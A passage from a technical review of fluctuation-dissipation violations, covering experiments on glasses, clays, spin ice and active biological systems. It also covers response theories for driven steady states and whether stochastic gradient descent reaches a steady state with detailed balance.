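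Different quantities need not share an effective temperature, even within a single simple system. The review *The effective temperature* (2011) describes an exactly solvable chain of spins suddenly cooled to zero temperature. The fluctuation-dissipation ratio $X$ tends to 1/2 for the spins themselves, but to zero for quantities that track the domain walls. The slow part of the plot also does not always have a single slope. In *Numerical renormalization of glassy dynamics* (2025), the effective temperature of one theoretical glass phase approaches a constant with age, while in another it remains non-monotonic at every age simulated.

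### Glycerol

Grigera and Israeloff (1999), in *Observation of Fluctuation-Dissipation-Theorem Violations in a Structural Glass*, built a close equivalent of the imaginary thermometer. They made a capacitor by rolling up two copper foils with porous paper between them and soaking the paper in glycerol, a syrupy liquid that forms a glass at about 196 K. They connected the capacitor to an inductor, forming a circuit that resonated at 7.7 Hz. Random rearrangements of the glycerol molecules drove the circuit, producing voltage noise with a sharp peak. They could work out the glycerol's electrical response from the peak's position and width, and the effective temperature from its height, so one recording was enough to measure both the fluctuations and the response.

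They warmed the sample to 210 K, cooled it to 179.8 K and recorded the noise as it aged. The effective temperature started a few kelvin above the bath temperature and took about $10^5$ seconds, roughly a day, to fall to it. The excess was only about 2%, so they checked whether chance could produce it. They simulated 500,000 noise spectra that obeyed the relation at 179.8 K, and none gave a fitted temperature above 183.67 K, while the five earliest experimental points were all higher. Leftover heat could not explain the excess either, since by a generous estimate it would have warmed the sample by only 0.05 K.

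If motions divided simply into fast and slow, those at 7.7 Hz should have settled within a fraction of a second, but they stayed too energetic for many hours. Grigera and Israeloff conclude that slower rearrangements must keep passing energy to them. An observable that fluctuates quickly can therefore still be out of equilibrium if it is coupled to something slow. The effect was clear only in a narrow range around 180 K. *The effective temperature* reports that, as of 2011, nobody had followed up the experiment in glycerol.

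### A spin glass

*Fluctuation-dissipation ratio of a spin glass in the aging regime* (Hérisson and Ocio, 2002) reports the best-known measurement of the whole plot. A spin glass is a magnetic material in which conflicting interactions freeze the atomic moments in disordered directions. The sample was a powdered chromium compound with $T_g=16.2$ K, and the observable was its magnetisation.

The spontaneous fluctuations were about as large as the response to a field of $10^{-7}$ gauss, millions of times weaker than the Earth's. Hérisson and Ocio detected them with a superconducting magnetometer (SQUID) and used the same coil to apply a magnetic field and to measure both the fluctuations and the response. This removed the uncertainty about how strongly the sample coupled to the instrument. They then measured a piece of copper, which is in equilibrium, to find the slope that corresponds to a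 known temperature.

In a steady state one can average along a single long recording, but an ageing sample has different properties at 100 seconds than at 10,000 seconds. Hérisson and Ocio therefore averaged over 320 recordings of 12,000 seconds each, more than six weeks of data, and cooled the sample afresh from about $1.2\,T_g$ to 13.3 K before each one. A test on a network that is still training would need many separate runs for the same reason.

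At short times the points lay on the equilibrium line, with a slope within 3% of the expected value. At longer times they curved away from the line, and their average slope corresponded to a temperature of about 30 K, more than twice the bath temperature. This was also well above the temperature from which the sample had been cooled, so the slow motions had not simply kept their old temperature.

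The shape of the plot beyond the bend is less certain. *Real spin glasses relax slowly in the shade of hierarchical trees* (2008) concludes that the data exclude a flat second segment, and therefore the idea that a spin glass is a disguised ferromagnet with growing domains. Hérisson and Ocio saw a curve, but *The out of equilibrium dynamics of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2007) argues that two straight segments would fit the data equally well. The plot also still depended on the waiting time, while the theory's predictions are for infinite waiting times. *Spin-glass dynamics* (2024) calls the experiment the first and most important measurement of its kind, but notes that it could not reach that limit.

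The size of the violation has some independent support. Kawamura, in *Fluctuation-dissipation ratio of the Heisenberg spin glass*, simulated a model spin glass and found an effective temperature of about $2T_g$ at any bath temperature. For the chromium compound this would be 32 K. *The effective temperature* also describes an experiment on magnetic nanoparticles that were suspended in glycerol and interacted like the moments of a spin glass. About an hour after cooling, the ratio of effective to bath temperature was 1 at $T_g$ and 6.5 at $0.3\,T_g$.

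### The dispute over Laponite

Laponite is a synthetic clay made of charged discs about 25 nanometres across. When it is stirred into water, the mixture turns from a liquid into a soft solid over several hours, without any cooling. Different groups measured the mixture's effective temperature during this change and got values ranging from the bath temperature to a thousand times that.

Bellon and Ciliberto (2002), in *Experimental study of the Fluctuation-Dissipation-Relation during an aging process*, compared an electrical and a mechanical observable in the clay suspension. They placed the suspension between gold-coated electrodes and compared its voltage noise with its resistance. Soon after preparation, the effective temperature at 1 Hz reached $3\times10^5$ K. It fell towards room temperature as the sample aged, and it was lower at higher frequencies. A sodium hydroxide solution of similar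 acidity and resistance showed no violation in the same cell, so the electronics did not cause the violation in the clay. They also hung a rotor in the clay and compared its random rotations with its response to a twisting force, and found no violation.

Jabbari-Farouji, Mizuno and colleagues (2007), in *Fluctuation-dissipation theorem in an aging colloidal glass*, also made a mechanical test, on a much smaller scale. They used focused laser beams to hold a silica bead about a micrometre wide in the clay. They shook the bead with one laser to measure its response, and blocked that laser to record the bead's free fluctuations. The effective temperature matched the bath temperature within experimental uncertainty from about 1 Hz to 10 kHz, over roughly eight hours of ageing.

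That uncertainty was about 10% for most frequencies and 30% or more at the lowest, where the ratio of effective to bath temperature rose from 0.75 to 1.4 over six hours. The experiment rules out an effect on the bead's motion as large as the electrical one, but it could not have detected a 2% excess like the one in glycerol.

Several other groups had used beads and reported a rising effective temperature. Jop, Gomez-Solano and colleagues (2008), in *Experimental study of out of equilibrium fluctuations in a colloidal suspension*, repeated their methods in one sample and traced much of the disagreement to the data analysis. One method compares beads in two laser traps of stiffness $k_1$ and $k_2$. The clay adds its own stiffness $K$, so in equilibrium the position of each bead has variance $v_i=T/(k_i+K)$. Eliminating $K$ gives

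$$T=\frac{k_2-k_1}{1/v_2-1/v_1}.$$

As the clay thickens, the beads move more slowly, and a short recording misses part of their variance. This affects the bead in the weaker trap first. With $k_1=1$, $k_2=2$, $K=0$ and $T=1$, the true variances are 1 and 0.5. If the recording captures only 0.8 of the first variance but all of the second, the formula gives a temperature of 1.33, so the missing fluctuations make the system look hotter. Jop and colleagues reproduced a dramatic rise in apparent temperature with 3-second windows and 16 minutes of smoothing. With 25-second windows and 5 minutes of smoothing, the systematic rise disappeared, although the late data remained scattered.

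They found other sources of error too. One group had measured the response in a laser trap but the fluctuations on free beads, and a small error in correcting for the difference could create a false peak in the effective temperature. In one of their own samples, separate beads drifted in the same direction, perhaps because of a leak or a bubble. Jabbari-Farouji, Mizuno and colleagues (2008), in *Effective temperatures from the fluctuation-dissipation measurements in soft glassy materials*, show an apparent rise in their data after 200 minutes and attribute it to calibration errors from changing the laser power.

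None of this explains the electrical result. Bellon and Ciliberto suggested that dissolving clay particles were releasing ions, which would disturb the voltage but not the rotor. The same group later found that violent, intermittent bursts caused the excess noise. Such bursts can dominate the variance even when they are rare. If the noise has variance 1 for 99% of the time and 10,000 during bursts in the remaining 1%, its overall variance is about 101, and the formula gives about a hundred times the true temperature, even though the material obeys the relation nearly all the time. *Intermittent origin of the large violations of the fluctuation dissipation relations* traces large electrical violations in rapidly cooled polycarbonate, a plastic, to bursts of this kind.

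The bead experiments also leave open whether the relation holds for the clay itself. *The effective temperature* points out that they track the motion of a probe, not that of the clay discs, and that the frequencies measured may have missed the ageing regime. It cites an experiment in which Maggi and colleagues used light scattering to follow the rotation of the discs, and found effective temperatures up to five times that of the bath at frequencies between 1 and 10 kHz. Jabbari-Farouji and colleagues had covered those frequencies with a bead and found no raised effective temperature, so the choice of frequency cannot explain this difference. The evidence suggests that the relation holds to within 10 to 30% for a bead in ageing Laponite, but may fail for the discs around it.

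### When a glass passes the test

A null result may also mean that the measurement was too short. *Violation of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem in glassy systems* notes that earlier noise experiments on spin glasses had found no systematic violation, and that experimenters had rarely reached the slow regime where theory predicts one.

In *Satisfaction and violation of the fluctuation-dissipation relation in spin ice materials*, Morineau, Cathelin and colleagues (2024) show that whether the relation holds can depend sharply on timescale. Spin ice is a magnetic crystal in which a local rule allows a vast number of arrangements of the magnetic moments. They measured magnetic noise and response in two such crystals, one containing dysprosium and one holmium. Below about 0.65 K, the magnetisation depends on how the crystal was cooled, so the crystal is not in equilibrium. The relation still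 held down to 0.3 K in the dysprosium crystal and 0.4 K in the holmium one.

At lower temperatures, there was excess noise below about 0.1 Hz, while the relation still held at higher frequencies. In the holmium crystal at 0.163 K, the noise at 0.01 Hz was about seven times what the response predicted, which corresponds to an effective temperature of 1.1 K. One cycle at 0.01 Hz takes 100 seconds, so an experimenter who measured for only a few seconds would have concluded that the crystal was in equilibrium.

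Passing the test shows that the motions within the measured window are in balance with the bath, but not that the system has explored all the states the Gibbs distribution allows. Elliott and Murfet's Ising simulation, for example, could have passed such a test while stuck in one of its two aligned states.

Even the spin-ice comparison depends on treating the noise and the response alike. A magnetised sample produces a field that acts back on the sample, with a strength that depends on the sample's shape, and experimenters usually correct the response for this. Morineau and colleagues found that their noise matched the uncorrected response. *Demagnetization effect on magnetic noise measurements in spin ice materials* (2026) argues that the sample's shape must also affect the noise, even with no applied field, and tests this in the same two materials. Correcting only the response would have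 made the relation appear to fail at temperatures where the crystals were in equilibrium.

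## What was found in driven systems, and what replaces the relation there?

A driven system can violate the equilibrium relation even after its distribution stops changing, whereas a glass violates it because it has not settled. A source such as a laser or a chemical fuel keeps supplying the driven system with energy, which the system gives off as heat. A probability current can keep circulating in this steady state, so experimenters cannot detect the current by checking whether averages have stopped changing. Likewise, a flat training loss does not show that a network has reached equilibrium.

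### The hair bundle of the inner ear

Hair cells detect vibrations with a bundle of fine projections. In the bullfrog's ear, many of these bundles oscillate without any stimulus. Martin, Hudspeth and Jülicher (2001), in *Comparison of a hair bundle's spontaneous oscillations with its response*, asked whether the cell drives this motion or the bundle is so soft that heat alone shakes it. They could not tell from the size of the motion, because a bundle's stiffness falls for small movements and can even become negative.

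They attached a thin glass fibre to the top of a bundle and tracked its position to about 1 nanometre. The bundle oscillated at about 8 Hz, with a root-mean-square displacement of 28 nanometres. They then moved the base of the fibre back and forth by 15 nanometres at a series of frequencies and measured the bundle's response. They calculated an effective temperature at each frequency from the two measurements.

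The relation failed at every measured frequency. At the highest frequencies, the effective temperature was about four times the real one. It diverged near 8 Hz and was negative below that. Negative values mean the bundle was giving energy to the fibre, which a passive system cannot do on average. A second bundle, which did not oscillate noticeably, had an effective temperature close to the real one throughout, so the apparatus was not the cause.

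A simple model of the bundle, with an active force that lags behind its position, gives approximately

$$\frac{T_{\rm eff}}{T}\approx 4\,\frac{\omega}{\omega-\omega_0},$$

where $\omega_0$ is the oscillation frequency and the 4 comes from the fitted noise and drag. At 16 Hz the ratio is 8, and at 4 Hz it is $-4$. No single temperature could correct the equilibrium relation for this bundle.

### Actin gels with and without motors

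Mizuno, Tardin and colleagues (*Nonequilibrium mechanics of active cytoskeletal networks*, 2007) built a simplified version of the cell's internal skeleton. It contained actin filaments, crosslinkers that hold them together, and myosin II, a motor protein that uses the cellular fuel ATP to pull on the filaments.

They measured the gel's mechanics in two ways. In the passive method, they tracked the free motion of a small bead and used the equilibrium relation to calculate its response. In the active method, they pushed the bead with a laser trap and measured the response directly. The two methods should agree in equilibrium, and *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics of Biological Matter and Cellular Mechanosensing*, a set of slides by Schmidt, one of the experimenters, shows that they do for a plain actin solution.

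With myosin present, the bead's low-frequency fluctuations were much larger than the measured response would predict at equilibrium, as the review *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (2017) describes. Hale, Sun and Wirtz (2009), in *Resolving the Role of Actoymyosin Contractility in Cell Microrheology*, estimated that the effect was equivalent to a 50- to 200-fold rise in temperature. Myosin also made the gel nearly 100 times stiffer, so it changed the response as well as the fluctuations.

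The violation appears at low frequencies because the motors build up tension gradually and release it suddenly. *Non-local fluctuation correlations in active gels* (2010) predicts that the resulting fluctuations have a power proportional to $1/\omega^2$, as experiments have found. At high enough frequencies, little of this motion remains and thermal motion dominates. *Nonequilibrium noise emerging from broken detailed balance in active gels* (2026) derives the excess noise from crosslinkers whose binding and unbinding break detailed balance.

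Researchers dispute whether the same happens in living cells. Hale and colleagues put beads 100 nanometres wide into fibroblasts, cells of connective tissue, and disabled the myosin with two drugs. Neither drug changed the beads' motion significantly, so the researchers concluded that heat drives it. However, they did not measure the response separately. If myosin motors both shake a bead and stiffen its surroundings, disabling them removes the active motion but allows more thermal motion, so the total may hardly change.

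Hale and colleagues also point out that most of the active myosin is in thick contractile fibres that the beads cannot enter. In a conference summary with the same title as their paper, Mizuno, Tardin and colleagues report that their description does apply to cultured fibroblasts. Schmidt describes experiments on whole cells held between two laser traps, in which the force fluctuations had the $1/\omega^2$ spectrum. As with Laponite, the result may depend on where the probe is.

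### A bead driven round a ring

Biological experiments show that the relation fails, but cells and gels have too many hidden variables for anyone to explain the failure fully. A bead confined to a ring in water has only one variable that matters. Blickle, Speck and colleagues (2007), in *The Einstein relation generalized to non-equilibrium*, swept a laser round a ring of radius 1.75 micrometres 567 times a second. Each pass dragged the bead about 10 nanometres, which amounted to a steady force of about 0.06 piconewtons. They also varied the laser's intensity along the ring to add hills and valleys to the bead's energy. The bead took about 5.8 seconds to go round.

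They tested the Einstein relation, $D=\mu T$, measuring $D$ over long times and $\mu$ as the change in the bead's mean speed per unit of extra force. Theory predicts that the driven bead obeys

$$D=\mu T+\int_0^\infty I(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

The correction depends on the local mean velocity $v(x)=j/p(x)$, the average velocity of the bead when it is at $x$. Under detailed balance, this velocity is zero everywhere. The function $I(\tau)$ is the covariance between the local mean velocity at the bead's position at one moment and the bead's actual velocity a time $\tau$ later. It oscillated with the period of the bead's revolution and decayed over about 2.3 seconds.

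Blickle and colleagues measured $D$, $\mu$ and the correction separately at five driving forces, with errors of 3 to 10%. The mobility term and the correction added up to the measured $D$ each time. The correction made up as much as 80% of $D$, which corresponds to an effective temperature five times that of the water. They did not resolve the violation by frequency, so the test covers only the long-time limit, or zero frequency.

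The violation does not always grow with the current. Blickle and colleagues argue that the correction should again become a smaller fraction of $D$ at large forces, where the hills hardly affect the bead and its local mean velocity becomes the same everywhere. On a perfectly smooth ring, a driven bead carries a current and produces entropy, but $D=\mu T$ still holds exactly.

Gomez-Solano, Petrosyan and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental verification of a modified fluctuation-dissipation relation for a micron-sized particle*, followed the response over time on a larger ring. Their observable was $O=\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the bead's angle. They recorded 200 undisturbed trajectories, then raised the height of the energy hill by 5% in 500 separate trials. The correlation term $C(0)-C(t)$ was about ten times $T\chi(t)$, where $\chi$ is the integrated response. In equilibrium the two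 would be equal. Subtracting a term for the current restored the equality:

$$C(0)-C(t)-\int_0^t\big\langle O(\theta_t)\,v(\theta_s)\,O'(\theta_s)\big\rangle\,ds=T\chi(t).$$

The two sides agreed within the error bars for the first 3.5 seconds, about an eighth of a revolution. After that, statistical errors grew, and the response was no longer proportional to the push. The experiment therefore confirmed the corrected dynamic relation at short times but did not test the static relation, which concerns the final shift.

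### Response from the steady-state density

The correction for the ring is one of several ways to write the response of a driven system. An older one, which Agarwal published in 1972, uses the steady-state density $p$ directly. Suppose a very brief unit force acts on a particle of mobility $\mu$. It moves the particle by $\mu$ wherever it is, so the density changes from $p(x)$ to $p(x-\mu)$. For a small push this is $p(x)$ multiplied by $1-\mu\,\partial\ln p/\partial x$. The particle then moves as before, and the change in the average of $\varphi$ a time $t$ later is

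$$R(t)=-\mu\,\Big\langle\varphi(t)\,\frac{\partial\ln p}{\partial x}(0)\Big\rangle .$$

The formula does not contain the temperature or assume detailed balance. It does assume that the push leaves the noise unchanged.

The particle in a plane that drifts downhill and circles the origin provides a check on Agarwal's formula. Its density is Gaussian with variance $T$, so $\partial\ln p/\partial x=-x/T$. The formula then gives a response of $e^{-t}\cos t$ along $x$ and $e^{-t}\sin t$ along $y$. Integrating each over time gives the correct final shift of half a unit in each direction, which the equilibrium relation fails to give. Both formulas use the same density, but Agarwal's also uses the correlation at later times, which the circulation affects.

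On a ring, experimenters can estimate $p$ with a histogram. *Finite sampling effects on generalized fluctuation-dissipation relations for steady states* (2011) confirms such a relation for a driven bead, but only after carefully allowing for limited data. *Experimental Accessibility of Generalized Fluctuation-Dissipation Relations for Nonequilibrium Steady States* (Mehl, Blickle and colleagues, 2010) validates two versions of the generalised relation and finds that the choice of observables strongly affects accuracy, even when the versions are equivalent in theory.

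Histograms quickly become impossible as the number of variables grows. With ten bins per variable, three variables need a thousand cells, and a million weights would need $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. One could assume the density is Gaussian and estimate only its covariance matrix, but for a million weights that matrix has about $5\times10^{11}$ distinct entries. The formula also needs the inverse of the estimated matrix, which does not exist if there are fewer samples than weights.

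### Response from entropy and activity

Baiesi, Maes and Wynants (2009), in *Fluctuations and response of nonequilibrium states*, avoid using the density by working with whole trajectories. They compare the probability of each trajectory with and without the push, and split the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities into two parts.

One part, the extra entropy that the push sends into the surroundings, changes sign when the trajectory runs backwards. The equilibrium relation uses only the form of this part. The other part, which measures the change in activity, is the same in both directions. For a system that jumps between states, activity is roughly how often it jumps, whatever the direction.

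Take the push $-hA$ and the correlation function $C(t)$ from the equilibrium dynamic relation, and write $\mathcal{L}A$ for the expected rate of change of $A$, given the present state, without the push. For overdamped motion and for jump processes the result is

$$R(t)=-\frac{1}{2T}\frac{dC(t)}{dt}-\frac{1}{2T}\big\langle\varphi(t)\,(\mathcal{L}A)(0)\big\rangle .$$

The first term comes from entropy and the second from activity. In equilibrium they are equal, and their sum gives the usual fluctuation-response relation. Away from equilibrium, each term still has a factor of one half, but the two need not be equal.

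When the circling particle is pushed along $x$, the entropy term gives its entire final shift along $x$, and the activity term gives its entire shift along $y$. Doubling the entropy term, as the equilibrium relation does, therefore gives the wrong answer.

Baiesi and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation of particles hopping along a line between two reservoirs. The two terms agreed when the reservoirs had the same density, but when the densities were very different, the correlation function alone gave a poor estimate of the response. *Fluctuations and response in a non-equilibrium micron-sized system* (2010) reports the first experimental test, again with a bead on a ring.

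The formula also implies that the equilibrium relation holds despite a current if the current flows along surfaces on which $A$ is constant, so that circulation does not change $A$. For the circling particle, this is true of any function of the distance from the origin. A change in the stiffness of the energy well therefore produces exactly the response that the covariance predicts.

In a large system, the activity formula is more practical than Agarwal's because it requires averages of a few chosen quantities instead of a density over all the weights. It also requires the rules of motion, which the designer of a training algorithm knows. But it assumes a heat bath with one temperature. Where the noise differs between directions, the corresponding formula contains the inverse of the noise covariance matrix, which for a million weights is again a million by a million. If some direction has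 no noise, that inverse does not exist. A change in the data can also change the noise, and the formula does not cover that case.

### The violation as heat

Harada and Sasa (2005), in *Equality connecting energy dissipation with violation of fluctuation-response relation*, connect the violation with the energy needed to keep a system out of equilibrium. Their equality concerns a particle's velocity. Let $\tilde C_v(\omega)$ be the strength of the velocity fluctuations at frequency $\omega$, and $\tilde R'_v(\omega)$ the part of the velocity's response that is in step with the force. In equilibrium $\tilde C_v=2T\tilde R'_v$ at every frequency. In a driven steady state, the rate at which the particle gives off heat is

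$$J=\gamma\left\{\bar v^2+\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[\tilde C_v(\omega)-2T\tilde R'_v(\omega)\big]\frac{d\omega}{2\pi}\right\},$$

where $\bar v$ is the mean velocity and $\gamma=1/\mu$ is the friction coefficient. The first term is the heat from steady drift, and the integral is the total violation over all frequencies.

They proved the equality for a particle driven along a periodic energy landscape and checked it numerically for a particle in a landscape that switches on and off at random. In one of the switching cases the particle had no net drift, so the violation had to account for all the heat. The integral of the violation was 16.891 in the model's units, and a separate calculation of the energy supplied by the switching gave the same value.

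The integrand in the Harada–Sasa equality can be positive at some frequencies and negative at others, because fluctuations stronger than the response contribute positive heat and weaker ones contribute negative heat (*Characteristic oscillations in frequency-resolved heat dissipation of linear time-delayed Langevin systems*, 2025). The same paper lists extensions of the equality to systems with inertia, correlated noise and delays. *Nonequilibrium Fluctuation-Response Theory in the Frequency Domain* (2026) expresses the violation of the fluctuation-response relation at each frequency in terms of the steady-state currents, and recovers the Harada–Sasa equality by integrating over frequency.

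The equality can be used to measure heat that no thermometer could detect. F1-ATPase is a rotary motor about 10 nanometres wide that turns by 120 degrees for each ATP molecule it consumes. Toyabe and colleagues (2010, *Nonequilibrium energetics of a single F1-ATPase molecule*) fixed one motor to a glass surface and attached a larger probe to its shaft. They recorded fluctuations in the probe's rotation, applied small torques with an electric field to measure the response, and used the equality to calculate the heat given off through the rotation. This heat plus the work done against any external load nearly equalled the free energy available from the ATP.

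The result implies that the motor passes almost all its energy to the probe. It also supports the equality, since the free energy of ATP is known independently. A shortfall would not have disproved the equality, because the missing energy could have gone into internal motions of the motor. *Theoretical Perspectives on Biological Machines* (2019) contrasts the finding with one for kinesin, a motor that walks along filaments, and cites a later analysis in which F1-ATPase reaches full efficiency only under certain conditions.

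For a system with many variables, Harada and Sasa's equality sums one violation per variable, and each violation requires its own response measurement. *Nonequilibrium fluctuation response relation in a time scale separated system* (2016) relates each variable's violation to the heat given off through that variable. Measuring only some variables can mislead, because one part of a system may absorb heat while the rest gives it off. *Fundamental limits on nonequilibrium sensing* (2024) shows that a part that absorbs heat can respond more strongly, relative to its fluctuations, than in equilibrium. For a network with a million weights, a direct calculation would take a million perturbation experiments, each covering all relevant frequencies. It would also need a friction coefficient and a temperature, which SGD does not provide. Even then, the equality would give the total violation but not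 the correct response of any particular observable.

### Bounds that need less information

If the exact response is out of reach, it may still be possible to limit its size. The static identity writes the response as a covariance between $\varphi$ and $\partial\ln p_h/\partial h$. The square of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, so

$$\Big(\frac{d\langle\varphi\rangle_h}{dh}\Big)^2\le \mathrm{Var}(\varphi)\;\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{\partial\ln p_h}{\partial h}\Big).$$

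The second variance is the Fisher information, which measures how easily one could detect the push from samples. *A self-consistent criterion for the range of validity of weakly driven processes* (2026) derives the bound this way. The two sides of the bound are equal for the mean position of a particle on a spring under a uniform force.

The Fisher information still depends on the unknown density. Dechant and Sasa (2020), in *Fluctuation-response inequality out of equilibrium*, get round this by comparing the probabilities of whole trajectories, which follow from the rules of motion. For a constant force $h$ that acts on one variable for a time $t$, with mobility $\mu$ and noise strength $D$, the bound is

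$$|\Delta\langle\varphi\rangle|\le h\,\mu\,\sqrt{\frac{t\,\mathrm{Var}(\varphi)}{2D}} .$$

It requires the observable's variance, the strength of the noise and the size of the push, but not the steady-state density. It holds with or without detailed balance.

The bound is close for short times and loose for long ones. After a time $1/(\mu k)$, a unit force has moved the particle on a spring of stiffness $k$ by $0.63/k$, and the bound is $0.71/k$. After ten times that long, the particle has nearly settled at $1/k$, but the bound is $2.2/k$. The bound is therefore of little use for estimating the final shift unless one knows how long the system takes to settle.

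Later work extends the approach to other kinds of push. *Fluctuation-response inequalities for kinetic and entropic perturbations* (2024) treats two ways of changing the rates at which a system jumps between states. A kinetic perturbation speeds up a transition and its reverse equally, as lowering the barrier between the two states would, while an entropic one favours one direction. *Finite-frequency fluctuation-response inequality* (2025) considers pushes that oscillate at a given frequency. *Spectral Duality and Thermodynamic Bounds on Finite-frequency Fluctuation Responses* (2026) shows that, in jump processes, entropy production limits the response to a kinetic perturbation at any frequency. *Cramer-Rao Inequality Generalizes the Equilibrium Energy Fluctuation-Response Relation to Nonequilibrium Steady States* (2026) applies the inequality to energy fluctuations. In equilibrium, the inequality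 becomes the familiar equality.

These bounds limit the size of a response but do not give its sign, so a covariance could satisfy them and still predict a change in the wrong direction. They also weaken as the force acts on more variables. If an equal force acts on each of a million weights with independent noise, the trajectory bound is a thousand times larger than for one weight. In a direction without noise, $D$ is zero and there is no bound.

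## Does stochastic gradient descent reach a steady state with detailed balance?

The equilibrium relation applies to training only if the distribution over weights is stationary and has no probability current. The weights may still be drifting after the loss has levelled off, and even a stationary distribution may have a circulating current.

### What keeps training from settling

Practitioners usually lower the learning rate during training. This weakens the noise, so the distribution the weights are approaching keeps changing. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) treats changes in learning rate or batch size as time-dependent driving. If the learning rate falls quickly enough, the weights stop before they have adjusted to the new distribution, much as a rapidly cooled liquid hardens into a glass.

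Training may also be too short to reach a steady state. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, assume that a steady state exists, but they acknowledge that deep networks are trained for only a few epochs, or passes over the data. With a single pass, every minibatch is new, but training ends when the data run out.

In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, the weights need about $1/(\eta h)$ steps to relax, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is 100 steps when $h=1$ and 100 million when $h=10^{-6}$. Movement in a direction with low curvature has little effect on the loss, because a displacement $\delta$ adds only $h\delta^2/2$ to it. In the linear networks of *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, the loss reached its final value while the slowest directions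 were still moving. For random Gaussian data with $P$ examples and $N$ weights, the smallest curvature is proportional to $(1-\sqrt{N/P})^2$ when both numbers are large. Going from 4 examples per weight to 1.21 therefore makes the slowest direction about 30 times slower.

SGD has no steady state on some losses. Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-Dissipation Relations for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, gives the example of a classifier trained on the cross-entropy loss without a penalty on large weights. Larger weights make its predictions more confident and lower the loss, so the weights keep growing, though only logarithmically.

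Symmetries of the network can cause another slow drift. Suppose the output depends on two weights $u$ and $w$ only through their product, as in the smallest two-layer linear network. Doubling $u$ and halving $w$ leaves the output unchanged, so the best solutions form a curve. Let $g$ be the derivative of the minibatch loss with respect to the product. One step changes $u$ to $u-\eta gw$ and $w$ to $w-\eta gu$, which multiplies $u^2-w^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2g^2$. Gradient noise keeps the average of $g^2$ above zero even on the curve, so SGD drifts along it until the two weights have equal size. If $\eta=0.01$ and $g^2$ averages 0.01, this takes about a million steps.

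*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) proves a general version for whole layers, in which SGD drifts until the gradient noise of the two layers is balanced. ReLU networks and the attention layers of transformers have this symmetry. The loss is constant along the curve, so a Gibbs distribution without a prior has constant density there, but SGD selects one point. A lower learning rate slows the drift but does not change where it ends, so SGD does not approach the Gibbs distribution as the learning rate goes to zero.

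SGD can also stop completely if the network fits every training example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero and the gradient noise vanishes. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) find this in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* when the labels contain no noise. Detailed balance then holds trivially, but there are no fluctuations from which to predict a response.

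Mathematical studies often assume that a steady state exists without proving it. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025), for example, assumes that its stationary density exists. Yaida expects a small learning rate to produce separate steady states around different minima, so that the training history determines which one a run reaches.

### Relations that test for a steady state

Yaida derives two relations that hold in any steady state of SGD and calls them fluctuation-dissipation relations. If the distribution no longer changes, the average of any quantity $O$ must be the same before and after a step:

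$$\langle O(w)\rangle=\langle O(w-\eta\nabla L_B(w))\rangle .$$

The right-hand average covers both the weights and the choice of minibatch. Setting $O=w$ gives

$$\langle\nabla L\rangle=0,$$

so the gradient averages to zero. Setting $O=\|w\|^2$ and expanding the square gives

$$\langle w\cdot\nabla L\rangle=\frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\langle\|\nabla L_B\|^2\big\rangle .$$

The left side measures how strongly the gradient pulls the weights inward, and the right side measures how strongly the random steps spread them out. For one weight with loss $hw^2/2$ and gradient noise of variance $c$, equating the two sides gives a weight variance of $\eta c/[h(2-\eta h)]$, or about $\eta c/(2h)$ when the learning rate $\eta$ is small.

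This balance is the first relation Yaida names. The second, obtained by setting $O=L$, relates the average squared gradient to the Hessian and the minibatch gradients for small learning rates, so it gives information about the curvature of the loss.

The derivation assumes only that the distribution is stationary and that minibatches are drawn independently. The noise need not be Gaussian, and detailed balance need not hold. Every quantity in the relations comes from the same unperturbed run, so they don't describe how the system responds to a perturbation. They also can't be used to detect circulation. In the earlier example of a particle that drifts downhill and circles the origin, the circular drift is always perpendicular to the position, so it adds nothing to the dot product of position and drift.

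The relations are useful for checking whether training has levelled off. Yaida tested them on two small image classifiers and used the agreement between their two sides to decide when to change the learning rate. Agreement is necessary for a steady state but does not prove that one exists, because a slow, flat direction contributes little to $w\cdot\nabla L$, for the same reason that it contributes little to the loss.

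### The diffusion approximation

Most theoretical results about currents in SGD rely on replacing its discrete steps with the continuous equation for $dw$. *Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics* (2026) derives this diffusion approximation by matching the mean and covariance of a single step. The probability density then obeys a Fokker–Planck equation, which gives the current at every point.

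Yaida objects that SGD does not become this equation in any exact limit. One unit of training time contains $1/\eta$ steps, each with noise proportional to $\eta$. Independent noise adds up as the square root of the number of steps, so the total is proportional to $\sqrt\eta$ and vanishes as $\eta$ goes to zero. In that limit SGD becomes gradient descent without noise, so the diffusion equation is an approximation for small, nonzero learning rates. In *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, the approximation agreed well with simulations even at fairly large learning rates. It also treats the noise as Gaussian, which is reasonable for large minibatches, although some researchers have observed extreme steps more often than Gaussian noise would produce them.

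Whether SGD can retrace its steps depends on the diffusion approximation. Suppose a model has one weight and is trained on two examples with losses $(w-1)^2/2$ and $(w+1)^2/2$, using a minibatch of one and a learning rate of 0.1. From $w=0$, a step leads to 0.1 or $-0.1$. From 0.1, the next step leads to 0.19 or $-0.01$, so SGD cannot step straight back to 0. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) show in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* that the reverse of an SGD step often has zero probability, which makes the usual entropy production infinite. They add a small artificial noise to get a finite measure. The diffusion approximation avoids the problem by describing the motion over many steps, and in this one-weight example it gives a steady state with no current.

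### When the current vanishes

Near a minimum, the current can be calculated exactly within the diffusion approximation. Measure the weights from the minimum, let $H$ be the Hessian of the average loss there, and treat the covariance $C$ of single-example gradients as constant. The steady state is then Gaussian, and its covariance $\Sigma$ solves

$$H\Sigma+\Sigma H=\frac{\eta}{S}\,C .$$

This equation holds with or without a current. The current is zero everywhere only if the downhill flow and the diffusion cancel at every point, which requires

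$$\Sigma=\frac{\eta}{2S}\,H^{-1}C .$$

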